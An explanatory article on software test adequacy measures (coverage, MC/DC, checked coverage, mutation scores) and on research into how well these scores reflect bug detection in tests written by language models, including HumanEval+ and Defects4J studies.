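# Test coverage and adequacy measures for AI-generated code and outputs

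## What it means for a program to be adequately tested

Software testing means running a program on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the expected ones. Programmers have long written tests alongside their code, and many companies run those tests automatically whenever the code changes. Large language models, AI systems that generate text and code, now write much of both the code and the tests, so one system may supply a program together with the evidence that it works. The person who has to accept the program may be a busy engineer, or an accountant who cannot read code. They usually receive a summary, such as a report that all tests passed and that the tests covered 94% of the code.

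Summaries of this kind draw on the theory of test adequacy, which has addressed the question of when a program has been tested enough since the 1970s. Its measures have exact definitions, but what they measure is narrower than most people outside the field would assume, as a three-line program can show.

### Tests, oracles and adequacy criteria

A test consists of an input, or a sequence of actions, and a check on the result. A test suite is a set of tests. The oracle is whatever decides whether a result is right. It is often an expected value inside the test, and sometimes a rule, a reference program or a person looking at the screen. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term to a 1978 work by William Howden and defines an oracle as a function that accepts or rejects a program's observed behaviour, possibly for only some inputs. The paper contrasts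 this with the "ground truth", an imaginary oracle that always gives the right answer and that nobody has outside trivial cases. The oracle problem is the difficulty of telling correct results from incorrect ones without the ground truth.

Testing samples a program's behaviour. A function that takes an amount in cents, up to 10,000 dollars, and a yes-or-no answer has about two million possible inputs, and a typical suite would try a handful. Trying all of them against a correct oracle would amount to a proof, but few real programs are small enough for that. Edsger Dijkstra concluded in 1972 that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that none remain. Sion and April (2026) make the same point about AI coding agents in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, arguing that far more programs pass a given suite than meet the specification, because the suite tests only a small part of the input space.

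An adequacy criterion is a rule for deciding when to stop testing a program that cannot be tested exhaustively. *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* (Zhu, Hall and May, 1997), a survey that is still a standard reference for the field, describes it as a function that takes a program, a specification and a test suite and returns either true or false, or a number between 0 and 1. A coverage percentage is one such number, and a company that requires 80% coverage converts it into a yes or no.

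In 1975, John Goodenough and Susan Gerhart, who founded the theory of test adequacy, sought a criterion that would guarantee a program had no errors if it passed an adequate suite. They required the criterion to be both reliable and valid. A criterion is reliable if all suites that satisfy it give the same pass or fail result for the program, and valid if, for every error, at least one of those suites can reveal it. Passing a suite that satisfied such a criterion would prove the program correct. Researchers soon recognised that no computable criterion meets both requirements, so the field began looking for workable approximations.

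Elaine Weyuker proposed axioms for test adequacy criteria in 1986, among them that the empty suite is never adequate and that adding tests to an adequate suite leaves it adequate. An early version of one criterion, mutation adequacy, violated the second axiom because it also required the program's outputs to be correct. A program could pass an adequate suite and then fail an added test, which would make the suite inadequate. Weyuker proposed dropping the correctness requirement. The other adequacy measures also exclude correctness. As Zhu and colleagues point out, somebody still has to check the outputs against the specification, but the adequacy score does not depend on the result.

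### Statements, branches and conditions

Take a shop with the rule that refunds above 500 dollars need a manager's signature. An AI system writes this program:

```
if amount < 500 or manager_signed:
    return "approve"
return "refuse"
```

The program wrongly refuses a refund of exactly 500 dollars without a manager's signature. Only refunds above 500 dollars need one, so the comparison should have been "at most 500". The AI system also supplies two tests, and the program passes both. They cover refunds without a manager's signature, with expected results of "approve" for 100 dollars and "refuse" for 900 dollars.

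The most common measure counts lines of code, or more exactly statements:

*statement coverage = statements that the tests run at least once ÷ all statements*

The refund of 100 dollars runs the first two statements and the refund of 900 runs the first and the third, so the suite scores 3 out of 3. Branch coverage counts the ways in which control can pass from one part of the program to the next:

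*branch coverage = branches that the tests take at least once ÷ all branches*

Here there are two, one for a true condition and one for a false one, and the suite takes both.

Full branch coverage implies full statement coverage, but full statement coverage can miss a branch, depending on how the code is laid out. *Guidelines on Minimum Standards for Developer Verification of Software* (2021) gives the example of an "if" without an "else". Suppose the AI system had written the program to set the answer to "refuse", change it to "approve" if the condition held, and return it at the end. The program would behave as before, but the refund of 100 dollars alone would now run every statement. Statement coverage would be 100% without any test of a refusal, while branch coverage would be 50%.

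Both measures treat the condition as a single unit, although it has two parts. In the two tests the manager never signs. If the program ignored signatures altogether, both tests would still pass. Modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, closes this hole by requiring the tests to show that each part of a condition can change the outcome on its own:

*MC/DC = conditions that the tests show to change the outcome independently ÷ all conditions*

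The two refund tests differ only in the amount and have different outcomes, so they demonstrate the effect of the amount but not of the signature. The suite therefore covers one of the two conditions. A third test, a 900-dollar refund with a manager's signature and the expected result "approve", differs from the unsigned 900-dollar test only in the signature, so adding it covers the second condition.

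Aviation engineers adopted MC/DC as a compromise. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, a NASA guide by Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001), explains that testing every combination of n inputs takes 2ⁿ tests, while MC/DC can be achieved with about n + 1. Some airborne software has decisions with 36 or more conditions. At a hundred tests a second, testing all combinations of 36 independent inputs would take almost 22 years, whereas MC/DC needs at least 37 tests. The aviation standard of the time, DO-178B, required MC/DC only for software at its most critical level. According to *Comparing Mutation Coverage Against Branch Coverage in an Industrial Setting* (2021), DO-178B's successor and the car industry's ISO 26262 also require MC/DC, but even 100% MC/DC does not guarantee the absence of faults.

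Path coverage, one of the stricter criteria, requires tests to follow every route from a program's start to its end, but a program with a loop can have infinitely many routes. Even the modest criteria can be impossible to meet in full, because a program may contain statements that no input ever runs, and no general procedure can identify them all. A score of 97% may therefore be the highest possible, or the tests may have missed an important line that they could have run.

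### Whether anything checks the result

All the measures so far measure only what code the tests run. If the expected results were deleted from the three refund tests, so that they called the program without checking its answer, every score would stay at 100%.

Schuler and Zeller (2013), in *Checked coverage*, proposed a measure that would notice. It starts from each assertion, the line in a test that compares a result with an expectation, and traces backwards through one run of the suite to every statement that influenced the compared value:

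*checked coverage = statements that influenced a checked value ÷ all statements that handle data or steer the program*

The refund tests score 100% on this measure when they include their expected results, and 0% when they don't. They reach 100% because each answer comes from one of the two "return" lines, and the condition decides which one runs.

Schuler and Zeller found a test in Jaxen, an open-source library for querying XML documents, that fed a series of queries to a parser without checking what the parser returned. The test was meant to confirm that the queries were well formed, so it was enough that nothing crashed. It was the only test in the main suite that ran the parser, and it gave the parser 83% statement coverage but 0% checked coverage. Adding one assertion, that the result was not null, raised checked coverage to 65%. This also shows a weakness of the measure, because a parser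 that returned nonsense would satisfy that assertion. *Where Tests Fall Short* (Maton, Kapfhammer and McMinn, 2025) has since studied such "oracle gaps", statements that tests run but no assertion checks, as a way to find weak tests that takes less computation than mutation testing.

Mutation testing takes a more direct route. A tool makes copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small deliberate change, and runs the suite on every copy. If at least one test fails, the suite has "killed" the mutant. Four mutants of the refund program will do:

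- "below 500" becomes "at most 500"
- "or" becomes "and"
- the manager condition disappears
- the final "refuse" becomes "approve"

The two original tests kill two of these mutants. Replacing "or" with "and" makes the program refuse the unsigned 100 dollars, and changing the last line makes it approve the unsigned 900. The other two mutants give the expected answer on both tests, so they survive.

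*raw mutation score = killed mutants ÷ all mutants*

*normalised mutation score = killed mutants ÷ mutants whose changed code the tests reach*

Both scores are 50% here because the two tests reach every line. They differ if the suite contains only the 100-dollar refund, which never reaches the final "refuse". That test kills one of the four mutants (25%), but one of the three it reaches (33%). A low raw score can therefore mean that the tests never run some of the code, or that they run it but check too little. The normalised score isolates the second problem but does not reveal the first.

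Some mutants behave exactly like the original on every input, such as the one produced by swapping the two sides of "or" in the refund program. No test can kill these "equivalent" mutants, so the standard definition leaves them out of the count, but finding them takes manual work. How closely a suite's success at killing mutants correlates with its success at finding real bugs has to be measured, and it varies with the setting.

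### A perfect score with the bug in place

The third test, 900 dollars with a manager, kills the mutant that lacks the manager condition and brings the score to 75%. The one remaining mutant, with "at most 500", differs from the original only when a request is for exactly 500 dollars without a signature, so the suite needs a test with that input.

AI-written tests often leave out unusual inputs. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (Shi, Luo and colleagues, 2026) examined 14,320 tests that four language models wrote for 895 complex Java functions. The tests that ran tried a negative number in 23.8% of the cases where the function could receive one, and an empty input in 38.8%, whereas average coverage of simple true-or-false inputs was above 93%. Ordinary inputs can run the same lines as boundary values, so line coverage may not reveal the omission. The strongest argument for mutation testing is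 that a surviving mutant does reveal it and points to the input that matters.

The test still needs an expected result. Suppose the AI system runs its own program with an input of 500 dollars and no manager, gets "refuse", and records that as the expected result. The test passes on the program and fails on the mutant.

| Test suite | Statement and branch coverage | MC/DC | Mutation score | Finds the bug? |
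|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 900, no manager | 100% | 1 of 2 conditions | 50% | No |
| Plus 900 with a manager | 100% | 2 of 2 | 75% | No |
| Plus 500, no manager, expected "refuse" | 100% | 2 of 2 | 100% | No |

Checked coverage is also 100%. But the last mutant, which the suite killed, is the correct program. If a programmer later notices the mistake and changes "below" to "at most", the fourth test will fail, and the programmer will have to work out whether the test or the correction is wrong. If the fourth test's expected result had been "approve", the same input would have revealed the bug immediately.

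Coverage measures which parts of the program the inputs reach, and the mutation score measures how sensitive the suite is to changes in the program. Both were calculated correctly here, but neither measures whether the expected results are right. *State Field Coverage* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of inaccurate oracle, those too weak to reveal many faults and those that misrepresent what the developer intended. Mutation scores and checked coverage help identify weak oracles. The fourth refund test has a strong oracle that expects the wrong result, so a higher score only means that the test detects more departures from the mistaken behavior.

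Copying a program's output into a test is a reasonable way to detect later changes, and programmers call the result a regression test. But such a test is not evidence that the output is correct. Hayhurst and colleagues reproduce an official warning that people who derive tests from code tend to take the code's own outputs as the expected results. The warning also covers missing functions. If the shop also had a thirty-day limit on refunds and the AI system omitted it, coverage would not reveal the omission, because there would be no line of code to report as uncovered. Under the aviation standard, engineers therefore first write tests and expected results from the requirements, then measure coverage to find code that those tests did not exercise.

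### Where the expected results come from

Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, give definitions that fit the fourth refund test exactly. A test triggers a fault if the faulty program's output differs from the correct program's output. For detection, the oracle must also object:

*detected = triggered, and output ≠ expected result*

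The program should return "approve" for the request for 500 dollars, but the bug makes it return "refuse". The test's expected result is also "refuse", so the test does not detect the bug.

Their experiment shows how far apart the two can be when language models write both the code and the tests. They collected 73,785 faulty AI-written programs, identified by comparison with reference solutions, and discarded the 43,272 that almost any test would expose. From the rest they kept the hardest for each task, 6,066 in all. On average, test suites that satisfied statement coverage triggered 32.9% of these faults, compared with 38.9% for branch coverage and 32.2% for mutation testing. Under all three criteria, the suites detected only about 1–2% of the faults. These rates do not describe AI-written code in general, because most faults were easy to catch and were excluded from the sample. The gap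 between triggering and detection is still informative, because the inputs were the same. Hamidi and colleagues attribute it mainly to incorrect oracles, since the models were shown the faulty code and tended to treat what it did as the expected behavior. When the researchers hid the code and gave the models the task description instead, detection improved by around 6.6% on average, which still left most of the triggered faults undetected.

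Hiding the code removes the temptation to copy it, but does not help if the specification was already misunderstood. An AI system that reads "above 500" as "500 or more" will get both the comparison and the test's expected result wrong. Sion and April observe that code and tests can then be "mutually consistent and jointly wrong". They recommend a separate verifier that works from the specification and never sees the builder's conversation or tests. In their trial on three small services with 46 planted faults, such a verifier detected more faults than the builder's tests did and revealed ambiguities in the specification, though it occasionally produced a false oracle. Using a model from another company did not improve detection further. The builder's programs were correct, however, so the result applies to incomplete tests rather than to the harder case of a shared misreading of the specification.

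Barr and colleagues sort the other possible oracles by source. Some faults, such as crashes, are obvious without a specification, but the refund program does not crash. An oracle can also come from related material, such as an earlier version of the program or a relation that must hold between results. For example, raising the amount should never turn a refusal into an approval. The faulty program satisfies this relation because it approves all refunds below 500 and refuses those of 500 or more that lack a signature. A formal specification would expose the fault if the shop had one and it expressed "above" correctly.

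When none of these is available, a person has to serve as the oracle. For the refund program, that person need not be a programmer. A shop manager who could not find the error in the code can readily say what should happen to an unsigned refund of exactly 500 dollars, but only if someone asks, and a report of 100% coverage does not prompt anyone to ask.

### Random samples of real use

A coverage figure also does not give the probability that a program will fail. Zhu and colleagues wrote in 1997 that the exact relationship between an adequacy criterion and the reliability of software that passes it remained unclear. Testing on inputs sampled from real use does let testers estimate that probability, using simple mathematics and without examining the code.

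Suppose the shop draws n refund requests at random from those it actually receives and runs the program on each, and somebody who knows the policy finds every answer right. If the program fails on a share p of real requests, the chance of n clean results in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the upper limit:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n*

After n clean runs, the failure rate p is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, because a program with a higher rate would fail at least once in at least 95% of such samples. The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3 and, for small p, that of 1 − p is close to −p. At this confidence level, the shop needs 299 clean runs to show that the rate is below 1% and 2,995 to show that it is below 0.1%.

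The refund bug affects requests for exactly 500 dollars without a signature. If one request in 50 is of this kind, a sample of 299 will contain about six of them, and the chance of missing them all is about 0.2%. If only one request in a thousand is of this kind, the sample will probably contain none (a 74% chance). The shop will then correctly conclude that the failure rate is below 1%, but an occasional customer will still be wrongly refused a refund.

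The guarantee depends on the oracle, as any test does. A clerk who compares the answers with the program's own earlier answers will get 299 clean runs whatever the program does. The guarantee also holds only while the program is used in the same way. If the shop starts to sell an item at exactly 500 dollars, the failure rate jumps even though the code hasn't changed. Once somebody has used the sample to repair the program, the sample no longer counts as random, and the shop has to draw a new one.

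Counting all failures equally is another simplification, since wrongly refusing a 500-dollar refund costs the shop less than wrongly approving a 50,000-dollar one. Zhu and colleagues report a 1993 method by Tsoukalas and others that divides the inputs into groups and weights each group's failure rate by how often its inputs occur and what a failure there would cost. If no failures turn up, the best allocation tests each group in proportion to its frequency times its failure cost, so large refunds should make up a larger share of the shop's tests than of its traffic.

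Hayhurst and colleagues argue that the usual statistical methods of quality assurance work for physical devices but not for software, which is one reason aviation relies on structural coverage. Their objection is sound against treating a program like a component that wears out. It has less force here because the randomness in the calculation comes from the selection of requests, and the program itself can be predictable. The method is ruled out for aircraft because showing a failure rate below one in a billion would take about three billion runs without a failure. A shop that can accept one wrong refund in a hundred needs 299 requests without an error and an afternoon of a manager's time.

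## Coverage and mutation scores against real bugs in 8,268 AI-written test suites

Coverage and mutation scores help a reviewer only if suites with higher scores find more real bugs. Researchers debated whether they do for human-written tests long before language models wrote tests, and much of the debate concerned suite size. Larger suites usually have higher coverage and find more bugs. If both rise only because there are more tests, a coverage percentage adds nothing to a count of the tests.

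### The dispute over human-written tests

Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, tried to separate the effect of coverage from that of suite size. They drew random suites from the developers' own tests for five large Java programs, including a library for handling Microsoft documents and one for drawing charts. The suites had 3, 10, 30, 100 tests and so on, up to 3,000 where a program had enough. There were 1,000 suites of each size for each program, 31,000 in all. For every suite they measured statement coverage, branch coverage and modified condition coverage, which is related to MC/DC but requires every combination of the conditions in a decision. They then counted the mutants each suite killed, using mutants as a stand-in for real bugs.

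The results are correlation coefficients, which run from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect positive one. Inozemtseva and Holmes called values below 0.4 low, 0.4 to 0.7 moderate and 0.7 to 0.9 high. When they ignored suite size, coverage had a moderate to high correlation with the number of mutants killed. Among suites of the same size, the correlation was only low to moderate, and stricter kinds of coverage were no better predictors than statement coverage. They concluded that coverage helps developers find under-tested code but makes a poor target. It Will Never Work in Theory's *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (2021), a blog post about the paper, says more bluntly that the number of tests has most of the predictive value.

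Mike Papadakis and colleagues used the same approach in 2018 to compare mutation scores with real bugs. *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020) describes the design. For each of 231 documented bugs in five Java programs, the Papadakis team pooled the developers' tests with tests from two automatic generators. They drew 10,000 suites of fixed sizes from each pool and another 10,000 of random size. The correlation between mutation score and detection of the bug was moderate to strong when suite size was ignored, but negligible to weak when size was fixed.

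Other researchers had reached the opposite conclusion. In *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014), Rahul Gopinath and colleagues noted that practitioners seldom choose between test suites and usually want to know whether the one they have is any good. They therefore compared 250 Java projects using each project's existing suite. Statement coverage predicted the share of killed mutants best, and adding suite size did not improve the prediction. Inozemtseva and Holmes objected that size could look irrelevant because coverage, which rises with size, was already in the calculation. Also in 2014, René Just and colleagues examined 357 real bugs and found a moderate to strong correlation between mutation scores and detection of those bugs, which persisted when they controlled for coverage.

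Chen and colleagues argue in their 2020 paper that researchers should not hold suite size fixed at all. The co-authors include Gopinath, Just and Holmes, who had been on different sides. Developers reach higher coverage by writing more tests, often one for each function or use case, and earlier work had found that large suites with low coverage and small suites with high coverage are both rare in practice. Suppose a developer adds 40 tests, coverage rises from 60% to 90%, and the new tests find two bugs. Researchers who compare only suites of equal size cannot credit coverage with those two bugs. They also rely on suites that nobody would write, such as 100 tests picked at random from the 1,415 for the Microsoft documents library.

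Their objection is convincing for the usual process of writing tests. Fixing size is still useful for the narrower question of whether coverage helps to choose between two suites of the same size, and there it helped a little. In all four earlier studies, higher scores were associated with more detected faults when size varied freely. But people wrote many of those tests, often with a requirement in mind, and the automatic generators in the studies did not try to infer what a program was for. Language models, by contrast, usually write tests after reading the code.

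### How the replication counted a detected bug

Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, repeated the two size-controlled studies with AI-written tests. Like Papadakis and Just, they used Defects4J, a public collection of real bugs from open-source Java projects. For each bug, it includes the buggy code, the fixed code and the developers' own tests. From its 854 bugs, they selected 318 methods (named units of a program, like the refund function) that tests could call directly, that existed in both versions, and whose buggy version failed at least one of the developers' tests.

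Eleven models from six companies wrote the tests. Two ran both with and without step-by-step reasoning, which makes 13 settings. In each setting, the model wrote one suite from the fixed version of each of 318 methods and another from the buggy version, so there were 13 × 318 × 2 = 8,268 suites, containing 101,123 tests in total. The prompt contained the method, some surrounding code, such as the other methods of its class, and an instruction to write unit tests. It included no separate specification of what the method should do.

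A suite detects the bug if at least one of its tests passes on the fixed version and fails on the buggy one. For the refund bug, a test of the unsigned 500-dollar refund counts if it expects "approve", but not if it expects "refuse". A test with a nonsensical expectation fails on both versions, so it doesn't count either.

This definition keeps false alarms out of the detection figures, but it requires a fixed version of the program, which a reviewer doesn't have. When a test fails, the reviewer must work out whether the program or the test is wrong. The experiment's detection rates therefore show what the tests could reveal to someone who investigated every failure and judged each one correctly.

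### Good for ranking models

Zhao and colleagues first looked at the suites that the models had written from the fixed code. These suites serve as regression tests for a program that is already right. They calculated each correlation in three ways:

- Across settings, each of the 13 settings is one data point, with its average coverage and the share of bugs that its suites detected.
- In the pooled calculation, each data point is a random draw of 100 methods with one suite each, from any of the models.
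- Within a setting, the draws contain suites from that setting only.

The correlations with bug detection, using average scores per method, were as follows.

| Measure | Across the 13 settings | Pooled | Within one setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | 0.617 | 0.368 | mostly below 0.2 |
| Branch coverage | 0.861 | 0.385 | mostly below 0.2 |
| Modified condition coverage | 0.573 | 0.379 | mostly below 0.2 |
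| Raw mutation score | 0.863 | 0.475 | below 0.4 |
| Normalised mutation score | 0.493 (not significant) | 0.511 | below 0.4 |

Across models, branch coverage correlated strongly with bug detection. It predicted detection as well as the raw mutation score did, and it takes far less computation. The normalised mutation score, which leaves out mutants that the tests never reach, was a weaker predictor. One possible explanation is that these models differed more in how much of the code their tests reached than in how well the tests checked it, but 13 data points are too few to confirm this.

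Suite size, the subject of the older dispute, had a pooled correlation of only 0.03 with the raw mutation score. When the researchers cut every suite to the same number of tests, branch coverage still correlated with detection across settings, at 0.68 for three tests and about 0.86 for five or ten. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference from the earlier results to how the suites were written. Inozemtseva and Papadakis drew tests from a large pool, so each extra test added new behaviour. Here a model wrote each suite for a single method and probably stopped when it had covered the cases it could identify, so a longer suite may only mean that the method was more complicated.

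### One suite at a time

The weak correlations within a setting matter more to a reviewer, who usually has one suite from one model. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in detection that branch coverage accounts for, which is about 74% for the correlation of 0.86 between settings and 4% for a correlation of 0.2. Averaging over random draws does not in itself weaken a correlation, so the figures within a setting are a fair guide to individual suites.

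An invented example shows how both results can hold at once. Model A's suites average 90% branch coverage and catch 50% of the bugs, while model B's average 80% and catch 40%. Within each model, suites with high and low coverage catch bugs equally often, which is close to what Zhao and colleagues found. If a reviewer receives a suite from B with 100% coverage and one from A with 75%, the suite from A is still more likely to catch a bug (50% against 40%). Average coverage ranks the two models correctly, but a reviewer who chose between these two suites by their coverage would pick the wrong one.

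This is probably partly because a suite's coverage depends heavily on the method it tests. Two tests can cover every branch of a short method, while a method with twenty branches may stay at 70% after a dozen good tests, and either method may contain a bug. Every model was given the same 318 methods, so these differences even out when the models are compared. The remaining differences reflect the models' skill, and a more skilful model may both cover more code and write better expected results. If so, telling a weaker model to raise its coverage would increase the coverage without making the model more skilful.

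Each setting produced only one suite for each version of a method, so these data don't show whether a developer would get a better suite by asking one model for ten suites for the same method and keeping the one with the highest coverage.

### When the tests come from buggy code

All of the correlations in the table are for tests written by a model that had read a correct program. A reviewer who receives a program and its tests from the same AI system cannot assume the program is correct, since the tests are supposed to check that.

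Zhao and colleagues illustrate the problem with a bug in Apache Commons Lang, a widely used Java library. Its method `StringUtils.equals` should check whether two pieces of text have the same content. Java has several types of object for holding text, including `String` and `StringBuilder`, which programmers use to assemble text. The buggy version used `String`'s own `equals` method, which returns true only if the other object is also a `String`, so it treated "abc" in a `String` and "abc" in a `StringBuilder` as different. The fixed version compares the characters whenever the two objects are not both `String`s.

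The researchers gave both versions to the same model with the same prompt template. The tests it wrote differ in one word:

```
From the fixed code:  assertTrue(StringUtils.equals("abc", new StringBuilder("abc")))
From the buggy code:  assertFalse(StringUtils.equals("abc", new StringBuilder("abc")))
```

Both times, the model chose an input that triggers the bug, comparing a `String` with a `StringBuilder`. Many testers would not have thought of it. But after reading the buggy code, the model mistook the method's wrong answer for the intended one. Like the refund test that expected "refuse", the second test passes on the buggy code, counts towards coverage and will fail only when somebody fixes the method.

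Zhao and colleagues report that Dong Huang and colleagues had studied this effect earlier with 11 models. Models that saw buggy code wrote some tests that exposed the bug, but substantially fewer than models that saw the correct version. A major reason was that their tests asserted what the buggy code did. Of the 16 earlier evaluations of AI-written tests that Zhao and colleagues list, only Huang's gave the models buggy code. Only four of the 16 measured detection of real bugs, and most relied on coverage and on the share of tests that compiled or passed.

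Zhao and colleagues also tested whether higher coverage helps detect the bug, by repeating the analysis with the suites that the models had written from the buggy versions. The correlation between coverage and detection was weak across settings, in the pooled draws, and within each setting, even though a suite that runs more of the code has more chances to reach the bug. They conclude that coverage measured on buggy code does not indicate whether the tests will detect the bug.

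These suites have no mutation scores because mutation testing needs a suite that passes on the original program. If that program has a bug, the tests that expose it fail, and the tester has to remove them before scoring. A suite with a mutation score of 90% on a program of unknown correctness may therefore have already lost its most valuable tests.

The Clean Program Assumption is researchers' term for choosing and scoring tests on a program presumed correct. Hamidi and colleagues cite an earlier study that avoided this assumption and still found that mutation testing led to higher fault detection, both with developer-written tests and with automatically generated ones. Adequacy measures can therefore still be useful for some kinds of tests when the program has bugs. They are least useful when the tests' expected results come from the same code as the bug.

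### How much weight the figures bear

With only 13 data points, both correlations are imprecise. By the standard formula, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.59 to 0.96 for branch coverage's correlation of 0.86 and about 0.10 to 0.87 for statement coverage's 0.62. The intervals overlap too much to show that branch coverage is the better predictor. The formula also assumes independent points, but two of the models appear twice and several come from the same company.

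The result also depends on how the scores are averaged. The correlation of 0.861 comes from averaging the branch coverage of each method. Dividing all covered branches by all branches instead, which gives long methods more weight, lowered the correlation to 0.54, just short of statistical significance. The correlation for the raw mutation score fell to 0.62.

Zhao and colleagues gave no coefficients in the paper for the suites written from buggy code. They described the correlations only as weak, which on their scale means below 0.4. With 13 settings, an observed correlation of 0.39 would be compatible with a true one as high as 0.77, so the comparison between models alone could not rule out a useful relation. The other two calculations agree with it, which makes the conclusion more secure. The correlations may also be weak partly because few suites written from buggy code detect any bugs,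 which would leave little variation in detection for coverage to predict.

All the programs were in Java, and the models received one style of prompt. Including documentation or a specification might have led the models to write different expected results. Zhao and colleagues cite work by Soneya Binta Hossain and others in which documentation helped models infer the intended behaviour from code that might be wrong. Defects4J is public, so the models may have seen the developers' tests in training. The researchers respond that a model reproducing those tests would have written the same ones for both versions, but the suites differed substantially.

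The bugs were mistakes people made in established libraries, and AI-written programs may not share them. Hamidi and colleagues' experiment partly addresses this limitation because it used faulty programs written by AI. There too, the suites encountered many more faults than their expected results caught. The models in the replication, among them GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025. Two later studies used newer models, but with mutants instead of real bugs.

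### Full coverage from the suites that ran

In *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python*, Al-Ahmad, Harshvardhan and colleagues (2026) asked models to write tests for whole classes, which group related functions with the data they share. They combined ten model settings, including versions of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, with four prompts and 100 Python classes, producing 4,000 suites. A suite counted as executable only if a mutation testing tool could run it to completion, which excluded suites that crashed, could not import the class or ran out of time.

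Only 2,099 of the suites, or 52%, were executable. Among these, the median line coverage was 100% for every combination of model and prompt, so coverage could not show which combinations were better. Its correlation with the mutation score was 0.11, partly because coverage was nearly always 100% and so varied little.

Averages that include only executable test suites can favor a model whose suites usually don't run. Only 137 of the 800 suites from the two DeepSeek settings were executable, and those covered more than 99% of the lines on average. A DeepSeek setting also had the experiment's highest mutation score, 96.2%, based on only seven of 100 classes. GPT-5.2 with medium reasoning had a lower mutation score, around 91%, but its suites ran for 78% of the classes.

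The experiment itself caused some of the failures. Its prompts gave the model a class name to import, sometimes with the wrong capitalisation. Claude models tended to copy the name exactly, which caused most of their failures. A programmer would correct this error in seconds, and a coding agent that could run its own tests would probably notice it. The 52% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often current tools deliver broken tests. It is better evidence that reports of average coverage also need to give the share of suites that produced any coverage.

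For a reviewer who cannot read code, a test suite that crashes is also less dangerous than one with wrong expected results, because the crash is visible. The reviewer loses that warning if a tool silently drops the crashing suites and reports coverage only for the rest.

The choice of model and prompt, and the interaction between them, accounted for about 5% of the variation in mutation scores among the executable suites. The rest was between suites written by the same model with the same prompt, so model and prompt are poor predictors of how a single suite will perform.

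The study's own 77-line prompt, with instructions to write tests that fail if an operator or a constant changes, had the best mutation score in seven of the ten settings. But it also had the lowest share of executable suites, 49%, compared with 57% for the shortest prompt, which had 18 lines.

### Inputs and error handling that the scores leave out

Shi and colleagues, whose figures on missing negative and empty inputs appeared above, studied what is missing from test suites that do run. They had models including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.6 Flash write tests, each under four prompting strategies. The tests tried null, Java's value for "no object", in only 34.8% of the cases where a function could receive it.

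Branch coverage can also miss such an omission, as they show with a single line of code. A program checks `if (obj == null || obj.isEmpty())`. One test with an empty text makes the condition true, and another with a non-empty text makes it false. Branch coverage is then complete, even though neither test supplied a null. If the programmer had forgotten the null check, both tests would still pass, but the program would crash when a customer left the field out.

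The tests were worst at checking error handling. Java programs handle unexpected failures in "catch" blocks, which might save a customer's order when the connection to the bank breaks. Shi and colleagues emptied these blocks one at a time and reran the tests, which detected the change in about 10% of cases. The tests detected 31% of changes to the "default" branch, which handles values outside the listed cases. A test has to trigger a failure to check a catch block, and the models mostly wrote tests in which nothing went wrong.

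An ordinary mutation score can miss this weakness because the tool may never create the relevant mutants. In Shi's configuration, PIT, the tool used by Inozemtseva and Holmes and later by Zhao and colleagues, produced mutants for only 45% of the catch blocks and 1.4% of the statements that deliberately raise an error. A suite can't lose points for mutants that don't exist, so its score may be high even when the error handling is almost untested.

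When the tests reached a result, they usually checked it well. They caught 84% of the changes that Shi and colleagues made to returned values, but only 62.5% of changes to the type of error raised. They caught about a third of a group of 163 mutants in which the function returned an object of the right kind with default contents.

The figures for missing inputs probably overstate the gaps somewhat, because the analysis could not determine 29% of the argument values that the tests passed to the functions. Some of those may have been nulls or negatives. Simple functions had the same gaps for negative and empty inputs, so code complexity does not explain them.

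Shi and colleagues also found 623 test files, about 4% of the total, with an expected result that contradicted the function's behavior. A coverage tool still counts the lines that such a test runs before failing. The researchers classified these expectations as wrong because they treated every original function as correct, although the functions came from public code that may well contain bugs. The 623 would therefore include any test file that expected the right answer from a buggy function.

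## Benchmark tests that passed wrong programs and failed right ones

Measuring how often a test suite misjudges programs requires judging the same programs in another way, and few companies pay for that in ordinary development. Coding benchmarks, which are fixed sets of programming tasks for comparing AI systems, are an exception. They usually count a task as solved if the AI's program passes tests that the AI has not seen. AI companies advertise their scores, so researchers have rechecked many of the programs that the tests accepted or rejected.

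Benchmark test suites have accepted wrong programs, usually because they lacked the input that would expose the fault. They have also rejected right programs because they checked a detail that the task never mentioned. The same suite can have both problems.

### Eighty times as many tests for HumanEval

HumanEval, which OpenAI released in 2021, has 164 short Python tasks. Each task gives the model the first line of a function and a description of what the function should do, and hand-written tests check the code it writes. Half of the tasks have seven tests or fewer.

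One task is to return the elements that two lists share, sorted and without duplicates. ChatGPT's program sorted the elements and then converted them to a set, a Python structure that does not preserve order. The few numbers in the original tests happened to come out in order, so the program passed.

In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) built EvalPlus, a tool for finding wrong programs that pass benchmark tests. For each task, they showed ChatGPT the reference solution and some of the existing test inputs, and asked for difficult new ones, which gave about 30 inputs per task. The tool then varied these, for example by adding 1 to a number, repeating an item in a list or cutting out part of a text. For 83 tasks, the researchers also specified which inputs were valid, so that the tool could discard invalid ones, such as a negative number where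 the task allowed only positive ones. The enlarged benchmark, HumanEval+, has 764 tests per task on average, about 80 times as many as before.

EvalPlus had too many inputs for anyone to write the expected results by hand, so it ran the reference solution on every input and required the AI's program to give the same output. These expected outputs come from a different program, so they can expose the AI's mistakes, unlike the refund test that copied the program's own "refuse". But they are only as reliable as the reference solution, and Liu and colleagues found defects in 18 of the 164 original solutions. One, which was supposed to check dates, lacked a pair of brackets and so rejected 31 December 1999 as invalid. None of the original tests caught this. The researchers rewrote all the reference solutions before using them.

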